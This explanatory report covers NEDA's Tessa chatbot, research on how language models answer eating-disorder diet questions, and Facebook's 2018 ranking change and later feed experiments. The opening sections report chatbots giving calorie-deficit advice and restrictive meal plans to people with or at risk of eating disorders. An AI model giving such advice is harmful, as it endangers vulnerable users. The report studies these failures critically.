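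Weight-loss advice is also psychologically dangerous, because people with eating disorders often experience restriction as progress towards a goal rather than as a symptom. Conason argued that advice to lose weight confirms the belief behind the illness, and that many visitors to NEDA's site are only starting to consider change. Weight-loss tips from an eating-disorder charity would probably influence them more than the same tips in a magazine.

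### Denial and withdrawal

Maxwell posted about her conversation on Instagram on 29 May. Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice president for communications, commented that it was "a flat out lie". Maxwell says Chase then asked for screenshots and deleted her comments. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent them.

Thompson told VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023) that 5,289 people had interacted with Tessa (she told The Daily Dot over 2,500) and that "we hadn't seen anything like that". Her statement is weak evidence that the fault was new or rare. NEDA could have seen the fault only in conversations that someone read or complained about, and Thompson didn't say how many of the 5,289 had used Tessa since its upgrade or had asked about losing weight.

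NEDA had also received at least one similar complaint. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed them on, and the text was quickly removed.

Thompson also said that traffic had risen by 600% the week before, that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, had been off-message. But most messages in a scripted course wouldn't prompt the software to recommend a diet, so the share of all messages isn't very informative. A better measure would be the share of people asking about weight loss who were advised to run a calorie deficit. Maxwell, Conason and Drago all got that advice without tricking Tessa, but three cases don't establish a rate, because people who got a sensible answer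 had less reason to post it.

### Who knew about the upgrade

NEDA initially said in a statement to Cheddar that Tessa "was hacked" and that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Michiel Rauws, who founded and runs Cass, instead pointed to a 2022 upgrade of the company's systems, which included an "enhanced question and answer feature" built on generative AI, software that composes new text. A Wall Street Journal report in the AI Incident Database confirms that Cass added AI to its chatbots that year, including Tessa.

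Rauws told Michigan Public that the change was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson replied that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. The contract might settle whether Cass was allowed to make the change, but not whether anyone at NEDA understood what the change meant.

Rauws also said that earlier in 2023 NEDA had reported another bad answer from the new feature. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to. If he is right, someone at NEDA had seen the feature's output, perhaps without realising that software had written it.

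The source of the snack advice is less clear. Rauws says it was prewritten text that had nothing to do with generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team never wrote it. It may have come from Cass's wider platform, which had already interrupted Body Positive with its own scripts during the pilot. If so, outside material was reaching users through the scripted system too.

### Replies and injuries

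The chatbot's replies are well documented. Several people published or shared screenshots, The Wall Street Journal reviewed Maxwell's, and NEDA accepted that the advice broke its policies. The news reports describe no user who relapsed or became ill because of the advice. The known testers were mostly professionals checking the chatbot. Maxwell said she didn't believe she would be alive if she had talked to Tessa while she was ill.

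Tessa's advice was therefore a clear hazard, but nobody has shown that it injured anyone. That isn't very reassuring, because someone who ate less after talking to Tessa might have seen that as a success and had little reason to complain.

### Evidence about an earlier version

By May 2023, Tessa differed from the chatbot in the trial in at least three ways.

| | Trial | NEDA's website, May 2023 |
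|---|---|---|
| Replies | Written in advance | Written in advance, with some newly composed |
| Questions outside the script | Usually a return to the script | Sometimes a new answer |
| Intended users | Women at high risk without an eating disorder | Planned to include people who screened positive for one |

The upgrade addressed the scripted version's most common failing, its inability to answer unexpected questions. But that inability had also protected users from dangerous answers to questions about subjects such as calories. The trial's evidence still applies to the eight scripted conversations, but not to the new answers, which participants never received.

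The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) calls the withdrawn Tessa simply a "rule-based chatbot". That describes the version in the trial, but the diet advice most likely came from the generative feature.

A company can't run a six-month trial after every update, but it can keep a list of risky questions and test each new version on them. That would probably have exposed this fault, since Maxwell's whole conversation took 35 minutes. Chan and colleagues had recommended reviewing transcripts regularly even after a programme is finished, because changes can introduce new faults. In their pilot, a system-wide reminder had stopped the unsubscribe command from working. Reviewing the transcripts took them no more than 60 hours over six months.

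Researchers can also test generative chatbots in trials. Linardon describes a trial of Therabot, a generative mental health chatbot, in which weight concerns fell over eight weeks compared with a waiting list. The participants included people at high risk of an eating disorder. The result applies to the version of Therabot tested, just as Tessa's trial result applied to its script.

General-purpose assistants make the problem harder because their operators update them often. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025) found that Claude's replies seemed to become more personable and sophisticated during data collection, and the researchers suspected an update.

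### Diet questions to current language models

People with eating disorders now also take diet questions to large language models, the software behind assistants such as ChatGPT. These models have no eating-disorder script to return to. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three small, older models with 11,712 artificial prompts. Each prompt combined some context about the user with a request, and either part could be risky. A risky context disclosed an eating disorder or included a possibly misleading claim, such as having a doctor's approval. A risky request might ask for a day's meals totaling no more than 1,000 calories. The table shows how often the models gave advice, with or without a warning.

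| Prompt | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky request, ordinary context | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Ordinary request, risky context | 54% | 6% | 54% |
| Risky request, risky context | 30% | 17% | 3% |

The models were much more cautious when the context was risky, but they almost always gave a very restrictive meal plan to someone who showed no sign of a disorder. A clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies and judged only 44.7% safe. The researchers deliberately filled most of the sample with risky prompts, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real users get safe answers.

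The clinician judged every full refusal safe, but refusing has drawbacks. In one of the ordinary requests, a person with anorexia asked whether they could eat butter. Refusing to answer avoids bad advice but may leave that person's fear of butter unchanged.

In *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, tested newer models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) with 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum. They sent each question alone and with 16 short user profiles that varied by race, gender and body mass index. Another language model then rated each reply for seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms.

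Flat refusals had fallen to 0.04% of replies, so safety depended on the quality of the answers. High-risk ratings were about twice as common when the question came without a profile. An explicit mention of an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 percentage points. The models had trouble recognising vulnerability from the question alone, even though many questions contained clues such as "UGW", forum slang for "ultimate goal weight".

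With profiles, the average safety scores were 83% for GLM, 80% for Gemma and 68% for Qwen. These scores sound better than they are because each of the seven kinds of risk earns two points if low, one if medium and none if high. A reply with one high risk and six low ones therefore scores 12 out of 14, or 86%, which is above all three averages. The rating model also rated risk lower than a human clinician did in 18% of comparisons and higher in 7%, so the true scores may be lower.

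GLM and Gemma gave safer replies to users with a low body mass index than to those with a high one, by about 15 points, and Qwen did so by about 25. Differences by race and gender were generally under five points. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is a stereotype of people with eating disorders as thin, white and female. Some of the extra caution may have been justified, because the profiles also included a goal weight, and a wish to be very thin is itself a warning sign. The gap is still worrying, because larger people get eating disorders too and most of the profiles mentioned an eating disorder.

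Models do better when someone describes the symptoms to them. Linardon reports that ChatGPT recognised a restrictive eating disorder in 90% to 100% of its responses to a written case, compared with 16% to 47% for clinicians, and that it always recommended specialist treatment. A person who asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month doesn't provide that kind of description. None of this research shows how often a language model's advice makes a real user ill.

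### Ways to constrain the advice

Said and Weilenmann propose separating the model that writes advice from a layer that controls how the advice reaches the user. Designers could set how direct the advice is, how it is explained and how easily the user can override it. For example, "You should go for a run today" might become a suggestion to take a light run if the user feels up to it. This could help with exercise, where the same advice may motivate one person and push another too far. They have not yet tested this framework.

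Tessa's advice already included a warning against rapid weight loss and a suggestion to see a professional, so softer wording wouldn't have fixed it. Pucci and colleagues likewise found that some replies opened with a warning and then gave the diet anyway. Advice for people with eating disorders needs limits on its content as well as careful wording.

Drago thought NEDA should have blocked all diet and weight-loss answers. That rule makes sense for an eating-disorder charity, but a general assistant also gets questions from people with good reasons to lose weight. Wang and colleagues argue that refusing every question about food would treat ordinary concerns as illness and withhold useful help. They want models to respond to signs of disordered eating in what people write, regardless of their size or whether they mention a diagnosis. Linardon recommends setting clear standards for acceptable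 replies and deliberately searching for questions that produce harmful ones. Linardon also recommends passing some users on to a professional, though NEDA was closing its own helpline when Tessa failed.

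## Facebook's 2018 change to promote meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the app, to favour posts likely to start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said this would be better for people's wellbeing. Within about a year, some of the company's researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and political parties told Facebook they had made their posts more negative to suit it.

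Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and that newspapers reported on in 2021. The documents are good evidence that the ranking favoured provocative posts, but weaker evidence about its effect on politics. They contain very little about whether anyone's wellbeing changed.

### The case for conversation

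A month earlier, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) had set out the reasoning in *Hard Questions*. They distinguished passive use of social media, such as scrolling through other people's posts, from active use, such as messaging friends. In one experiment they described, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. In a study by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness and depression, especially if they were talking with close friends.

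Zuckerberg told his product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) instead of relevant content. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, at least in the short term, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. The feed would also favour posts that inspired back-and-forth discussion, such as a friend's request for advice or a much-discussed news article.

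The research supported the first half of this plan better than the second. The benefits it found came from contact with people's own friends, and Ginsberg and Burke write that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough. None of the studies they describe found that arguing with a stranger under a news article, which is also active use, makes people happier. In one study they cite, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. More interaction was therefore a doubtful proxy for wellbeing from the start.

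### Falling comments

Facebook also had a commercial reason to want more conversation. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Staff never found out why the numbers had fallen, but concluded that professionally made content, including video, was probably part of the problem.

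Both motives supported the same remedy. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the overlap made mistakes harder to notice. Facebook used comments as a proxy for meaningful contact and also wanted more of them for business reasons, so a rise in comments would look like success even if the conversations were getting worse.

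### Points for each interaction

Facebook set the values of different interactions in little more than a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The values Facebook set also partly reflected experiments with extra likes and comments, which the company used to predict how much feedback would lead people to write more posts.

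For the first half of 2018, the main values were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "So sorry about your dog" and "You people are all idiots" would each earn 30 points. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's user research looked limited because it didn't appear to cover the content of posts or comments.

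Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the closeness of the people involved. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The company used these points to measure interactions that had already happened, but to order a feed it had to predict them. As the Knight First Amendment Institute reconstructs the formula, the ranking score was

score = closeness × sum of (predicted probability × points)

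Suppose a user's feed has room for only one of two posts, a cousin's photo of a new baby or a friend's reshare of a political party's attack on its opponents over immigration. The probabilities below are invented, and both posts have a closeness of 1.

| Interaction | Photo: chance | Photo: score | Attack: chance | Attack: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 40% | 0.40 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Reaction | 10% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.50 |
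| Plain reshare | 0% | 0.00 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Significant comment | 3% | 0.90 | 8% | 2.40 |
| Total | | 1.80 | | 3.15 |

The attack ranks first, even though the user is eight times as likely to like the photo. If every interaction were worth one point, the photo would rank first, with a score of 0.53 to the attack's 0.27. Most of the attack's score comes from an 8% chance that the user will comment, and the formula doesn't account for whether that comment would be friendly.

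The closeness multiplier gave family photos some protection. If the attack came directly from the party's page and Facebook treated the party as a stranger, the attack's score would fall to 0.95 and the photo would rank first. But if a friend reshared the attack, it could avoid this reduction and rank higher, assuming that Facebook used the friend's closeness to score the reshared post.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the new metric wasn't a "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. That is true, but giving them different weights could still change which posts came first.

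### Points from further down the chain

The formula also had a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's ranking if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore appear near the top of a user's feed partly because other people were likely to react to it later.

Suppose the system predicts that a reshare of the attack would earn another 40 points from people further down the chain. Since the user has a 4% chance of resharing it, this adds 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 points, raising its score from 3.15 to 4.75. The baby photo stays at 1.80 because the user won't reshare it. Facebook has not published the exact calculation, but any version of this rule favours posts likely to be reshared widely over posts that matter only to one family.

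Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Facebook lowered the scores of posts that its systems judged harmful. But in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report for The Washington Post that a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. A post with a billion points would still have 500 million after Facebook halved its score, and would stay at the top of the feed.

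### What improved

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, comments declined more slowly and, for the most part, more people used Facebook each day. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes, the metric also increased social interactions and revenue during 2018.

Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, whereas Metz writes that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be right if people spent less time in other parts of Facebook, such as its video section, but neither report shows whether they did. This discrepancy weakens the evidence that the change reduced passive viewing.

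The results also varied by country. In April 2018, the company found that the new metric was reducing daily use among Android users in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined the metric with more recommended video, the kind of content it had set out to reduce.

According to one internal memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. This benefit is closer to the stated aim, and it supports the decision to favour friends and family. But the memo compared two kinds of post, so it doesn't show that the average feed became more trustworthy after January 2018.

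Neither report includes data on whether users became happier or less lonely. The closest evidence comes from surveys in the summer of 2018, in which many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. That is a bad sign, but people often dislike changes to a familiar app, and the reports don't include the share of users who were unhappy or a comparison with users on the old ranking.

### How publishers adapted

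A ranking change can alter a feed even if nobody writes anything new, because it moves existing posts up or down. It can also change what people write. If angry posts start to reach more people, publishers and political parties that watch which of their posts do well have a reason to produce more angry ones.

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of ...". The post had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals and self-care were struggling. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

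BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, as its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But Facebook's data scientists took the email seriously. In a memo that mentioned it, they warned of "unhealthy side effects" on some kinds of public posts, including political ones and news.

Another memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", from November 2018, found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The finding shows that publishers could profit from annoying people. It doesn't show that the negative comments caused the clicks, since a shocking headline could produce both. It also doesn't show that the pattern was new in 2018.

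Facebook's tests before the launch were unlikely to show how publishers would adapt. The company tried three versions of the metric on subsets of users. Publishers have little reason to rewrite their posts until a change reaches more than a small fraction of their audience, so such tests mainly measure how users react to existing posts.

### How political parties adapted

The best-known figure about the change comes from Poland. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and that the team attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried not to rely on such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

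The 80% figure is the party's own estimate, and the report doesn't name the party. Politicians also have a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices. Stars and Stripes (2021), republishing a Washington Post report, describes an outside check by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that Civic Platform, the main opposition party, became more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the ranking change. The main page of the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018.

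This doesn't refute the estimate, because it may have come from another party and Batorski looked only at official pages. He notes that much of the parties' online fighting takes place elsewhere. He also found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. So there is better evidence that parties had a stronger incentive to be negative than there is for how far any of them responded to it.

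Some parties may have gained without changing. Confederation, a far-right Polish party formed in late 2018, won 7% of the vote in a parliamentary election a year later. The head of its social media team, Tomasz Grabarczyk, attributed about 70% of its success to Facebook and said the party was good at "emotional messages". It also had unusually young and enthusiastic supporters, which could explain much of its online success however Facebook ranked posts.

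In Spain, the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This rise is also often linked to Facebook's change, but the period began before the new ranking did, and the conflict itself gave people reasons to be angry.

### How far to trust the memos

Journalists chose which memos to quote, and they had reason to prefer those that found problems. Many of the employees who wrote the memos also worked on teams whose job was to look for problems. Gizmodo has since published batches of the leaked documents in redacted form, so readers can see some of them whole. However, the employees were writing for colleagues who could check their data, and they had little to gain from making their employer look bad.

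Facebook did not deny that the memos were real. Its spokesman Andy Stone told The Wall Street Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions in the US had grown for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* includes a longer statement, in which the company also said meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing than the alternative.

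The point about history is a good reason not to blame the ranking for polarisation in general. But the data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties were responding. That could be true even if political divisions had many older causes and the change had no measurable effect on how much voters disliked each other. None of these memos included a test of that effect.

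### Political posts on the pages people follow

Outside researchers have since looked for signs of the change in other data. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. They took a 10% sample of these and used a language model to classify about 187 million posts from 2012 to 2023 as political or not.

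Researchers estimated the effect of the 2018 change by fitting a statistical model to the years before it, projecting what would have happened without the change, and comparing the projection with what did happen. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so a 15.5% rise would take the political share from, say, 16% of posts to about 18.5%.

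The number of political posts barely changed, so their share rose because there were fewer non-political posts. In the example, non-political posts would have to fall by about 16%. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered out non-political posts that got little engagement, while political posts remained because they provoke discussion.

Their data can't show this directly, because it covers what the pages published, not what appeared in anyone's feed. A post that the ranking formula hid from users would still be in the data. If the ranking caused the fall, it probably did so by discouraging non-political pages from posting. That would fit the complaints from publishers who lost traffic, but it fits less well with the idea that parties and news sites responded by posting more about politics.

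Facebook was showing fewer posts from pages in general, so politics could have become a larger share of what pages published but a smaller share of what users saw. The classification doesn't separate angry political posts from calm ones. The first year also included the 2018 midterm elections, and the four-year period included a presidential election and the pandemic. Zaman and colleagues describe their results as evidence of the direction of the effect and warn against reading them as precise causal estimates.

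### News engagement after the change

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2025) used Facebook data on how Americans interacted with links to 1,231 popular news sites between 2017 and 2020. Engagement with these links fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020. Views of the links followed the same pattern, which is surprising because the 2018 change was meant to show people less from publishers. Links to other kinds of site had a similar turning point, so the cause was probably not specific to news.

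The researchers also measured the gap in average political leaning between the sites conservatives clicked on and the sites liberals clicked on. This gap had been shrinking before the 2018 change. Afterwards, both the gap and the share of clicks going to low-quality sites grew moderately, then gradually declined until early 2020. If the new ranking did push people towards more partisan and less reliable news, the effect seems to have been modest and temporary.

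Fraxanet and colleagues propose a feedback loop as an explanation. The most liberal and most conservative users comment more per view than people in the middle, and they also read more partisan sites. A formula that gives many points to comments will therefore give extra weight to the posts these users prefer. More people then see those posts, some of them comment, and the posts rise further. The data are consistent with this, but the researchers say they can't separate the effects of the ranking from those of other events, and they make no causal claim.

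*Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) compared posts from local party pages in the US. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more often. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports no similar jump on Twitter. A general surge in Republican enthusiasm is therefore a less likely explanation, unless the enthusiasts mostly used Facebook.

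The timing fits less well, because the jump came in autumn 2018, several months after the announcement and around the midterms. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding "implausible", pointing out that the change reduced public content such as party posts. That doesn't rule out the finding, because a party could lose reach on most of its posts and still gain shares overall if a few provocative ones spread widely.

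### The angry reaction

Much of the public criticism focused on one emoji. Facebook had introduced five reactions beyond the like, and from 2017 each was worth five likes, including "angry". Zuckerberg even encouraged a user to express dislike with the angry reaction, although using it would lead the system to show more such posts. Merrill and Oremus trace how the values changed:

| Period | Angry | Love and sad |
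|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| After a cut in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| After a cut in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes the fair criticism that the Post's headline, about five points for anger, is misleading because all the new reactions got the same weight. The angry reaction was also rare. According to a document from 2020, users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced about 2.1 billion points, less than 2% of the points from all three.

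But a small share of all points can still matter a lot for particular posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and false health claims. Staff proposed lowering the value of several reactions that year, but plans for a worldwide change fell through at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won, which meant treating all emotions alike. Another had argued that anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

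Facebook finally set the angry reaction's weight to zero in autumn 2020, after research found that users consistently disliked getting it on their own posts. Public relations also played a part, as staff had asked the communications team whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend.

After Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. This suggests Facebook could have made the cut earlier without losing much user activity. However, Facebook was also raising the value of love and sad reactions and had stopped counting one-character comments, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement.

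### Fixes proposed in 2019 and 2020

The larger proposals concerned reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Later, the team responsible for content quality focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing it for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

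The team wanted to go further and remove the boost from other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and summarised his answer in a memo that April. He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI metric as a proxy for something good for users. Two years later, it would not launch a fix for the metric's side effects if the fix lowered the metric much, even if the drop came from fewer arguments in the comments.

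Zuckerberg's caution was partly reasonable, because reducing the boost everywhere would also have made it harder for harmless posts to spread, such as a fundraiser or news of a lost child. But the condition depended on how many interactions Facebook would lose, regardless of how many were worth keeping.

In 2020, Facebook also cut the value of a reshare to 1.5 points but kept the value of comments high. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that this may have backfired too, because it left comments as by far the most valuable interaction, and divisive posts reliably attract them. It quotes a former Fox News social media producer, who said the network would "intentionally post content that would be divisive and elicit a lot of comments".

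The news data offer some support. Fraxanet and colleagues found that the partisan gap and the share of clicks on low-quality sites both rose sharply in early 2020, even though engagement was falling. They also found that commenting is more concentrated among the most partisan users than sharing is, so shifting weight from reshares to comments could have given those users more influence. But the pandemic began in the same months and brought a surge of bad information, and the researchers could not separate its effects from those of the change in weighting. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

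## Later attempts to make the Facebook feed calmer

Facebook's 2018 formula favoured posts that people were likely to comment on or share, and many of those posts were divisive. Researchers and the company have since tried removing reshared posts, restoring chronological order, and showing less politics, but each change had a drawback. People whose feeds had no reshares saw less from untrustworthy sources but knew less about the news. Chronological feeds were more civil but contained more from untrustworthy sources. When Facebook showed less politics, reactions to reputable news outlets fell along with reactions to low-quality ones. The first two changes had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and the main study of the third didn't measure attitudes.

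### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta staff tested the first two remedies around the 2020 US presidential election. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the effects of removing reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by the same team, reports the effects of giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Both experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the control groups kept their ranked feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users took part in each experiment, and about 21,000 Instagram users took part in the chronological feed experiment, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

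The participants were not typical users. Only 1.3% of people who saw the invitation agreed to take part (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*), and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the US. The researchers weighted their main results to make them more representative.

### Removing reshared posts

Much of the politics on Facebook reaches people through reshares. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and all political content by nearly 20%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Posts from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 1.8%. People spent only about 5% less time on Facebook.

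But participants without reshares also knew slightly less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations. Guess and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for all users. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshares come from trustworthy sources more often than from untrustworthy ones, so on balance they leave people better informed.

The remedy also worked against the 2018 aim of showing people more from their friends. Iyer reports that friends' share of the feed fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from groups rose by 8.

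The researchers had predicted the loss of knowledge. They had also expected less affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own), but found no significant change in it or in any other political attitude they measured.

### Restoring chronological order

The chronological feed had mixed effects on what people saw. The table shows the average make-up of ranked and chronological feeds. The chronological figures are calculated from the changes that the University of Texas at Austin reports.

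| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

In a chronological Facebook feed, uncivil content fell by 43% and content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%. This is probably because chronological order doesn't reward posts for attracting comments, as insults often do, or penalize posts judged harmful. It also gives the most space to whoever posts most often. An expert writing for Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a chronological feed has no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers".

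People with a chronological feed also spent about 21% less time on Facebook than the control group did. They spent 37% more time on it than the average user, compared with 73% more in the control group. Iyer's primer gives the fall as 73%, apparently by mistake. If the number of posts they saw fell in line with their time, they saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources but about 9% fewer political posts, even though politics made up a larger share of the feed.

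Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2.2 extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (about 5.6 extra hours). Both apps also have ranked feeds, so people were partly swapping one recommender for another.

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

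### How much the experiments rule out

The chronological experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a large effect within three months is unlikely, though a small one is still possible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that feeds altered to promote constructive posts reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations.

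A bigger limitation is that the experiments changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends still had ranked feeds and shared posts from them, and publishers and parties had no new reason to change what they wrote. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the chronological experiment. If ranking does harm mainly by changing what parties post, as some European parties told Facebook in 2019, changing the feeds of a few thousand people won't reveal that harm.

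Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticise the comparison with the control group. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the paper on the chronological feed did not mention. The control group's feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment. Using separate data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day.

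This weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources but probably doesn't reverse it. If the emergency changes had cut such content by 24% throughout the experiment, an ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 3.4% instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then have been 28% higher than the ranked feed's share, instead of 69% higher. The right correction may be smaller, because the changes came after election day and could have affected only a little over half of the experiment. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently.

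The emergency changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, because a remedy has less to improve when the ranked feed is already milder. A newer result from the same project makes this less likely, at least for untrustworthy content. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut people's exposure to such sources by about 70% for several months and found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content.

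Meta's involvement is another concern. The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate its independence and rigour, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that made the researchers less independent.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

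Taking people off a ranked feed may also fail to undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this without X's cooperation. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the study, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching in both directions.

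The table shows intent-to-treat effects in standard deviations. The effects in each column are relative to people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
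| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

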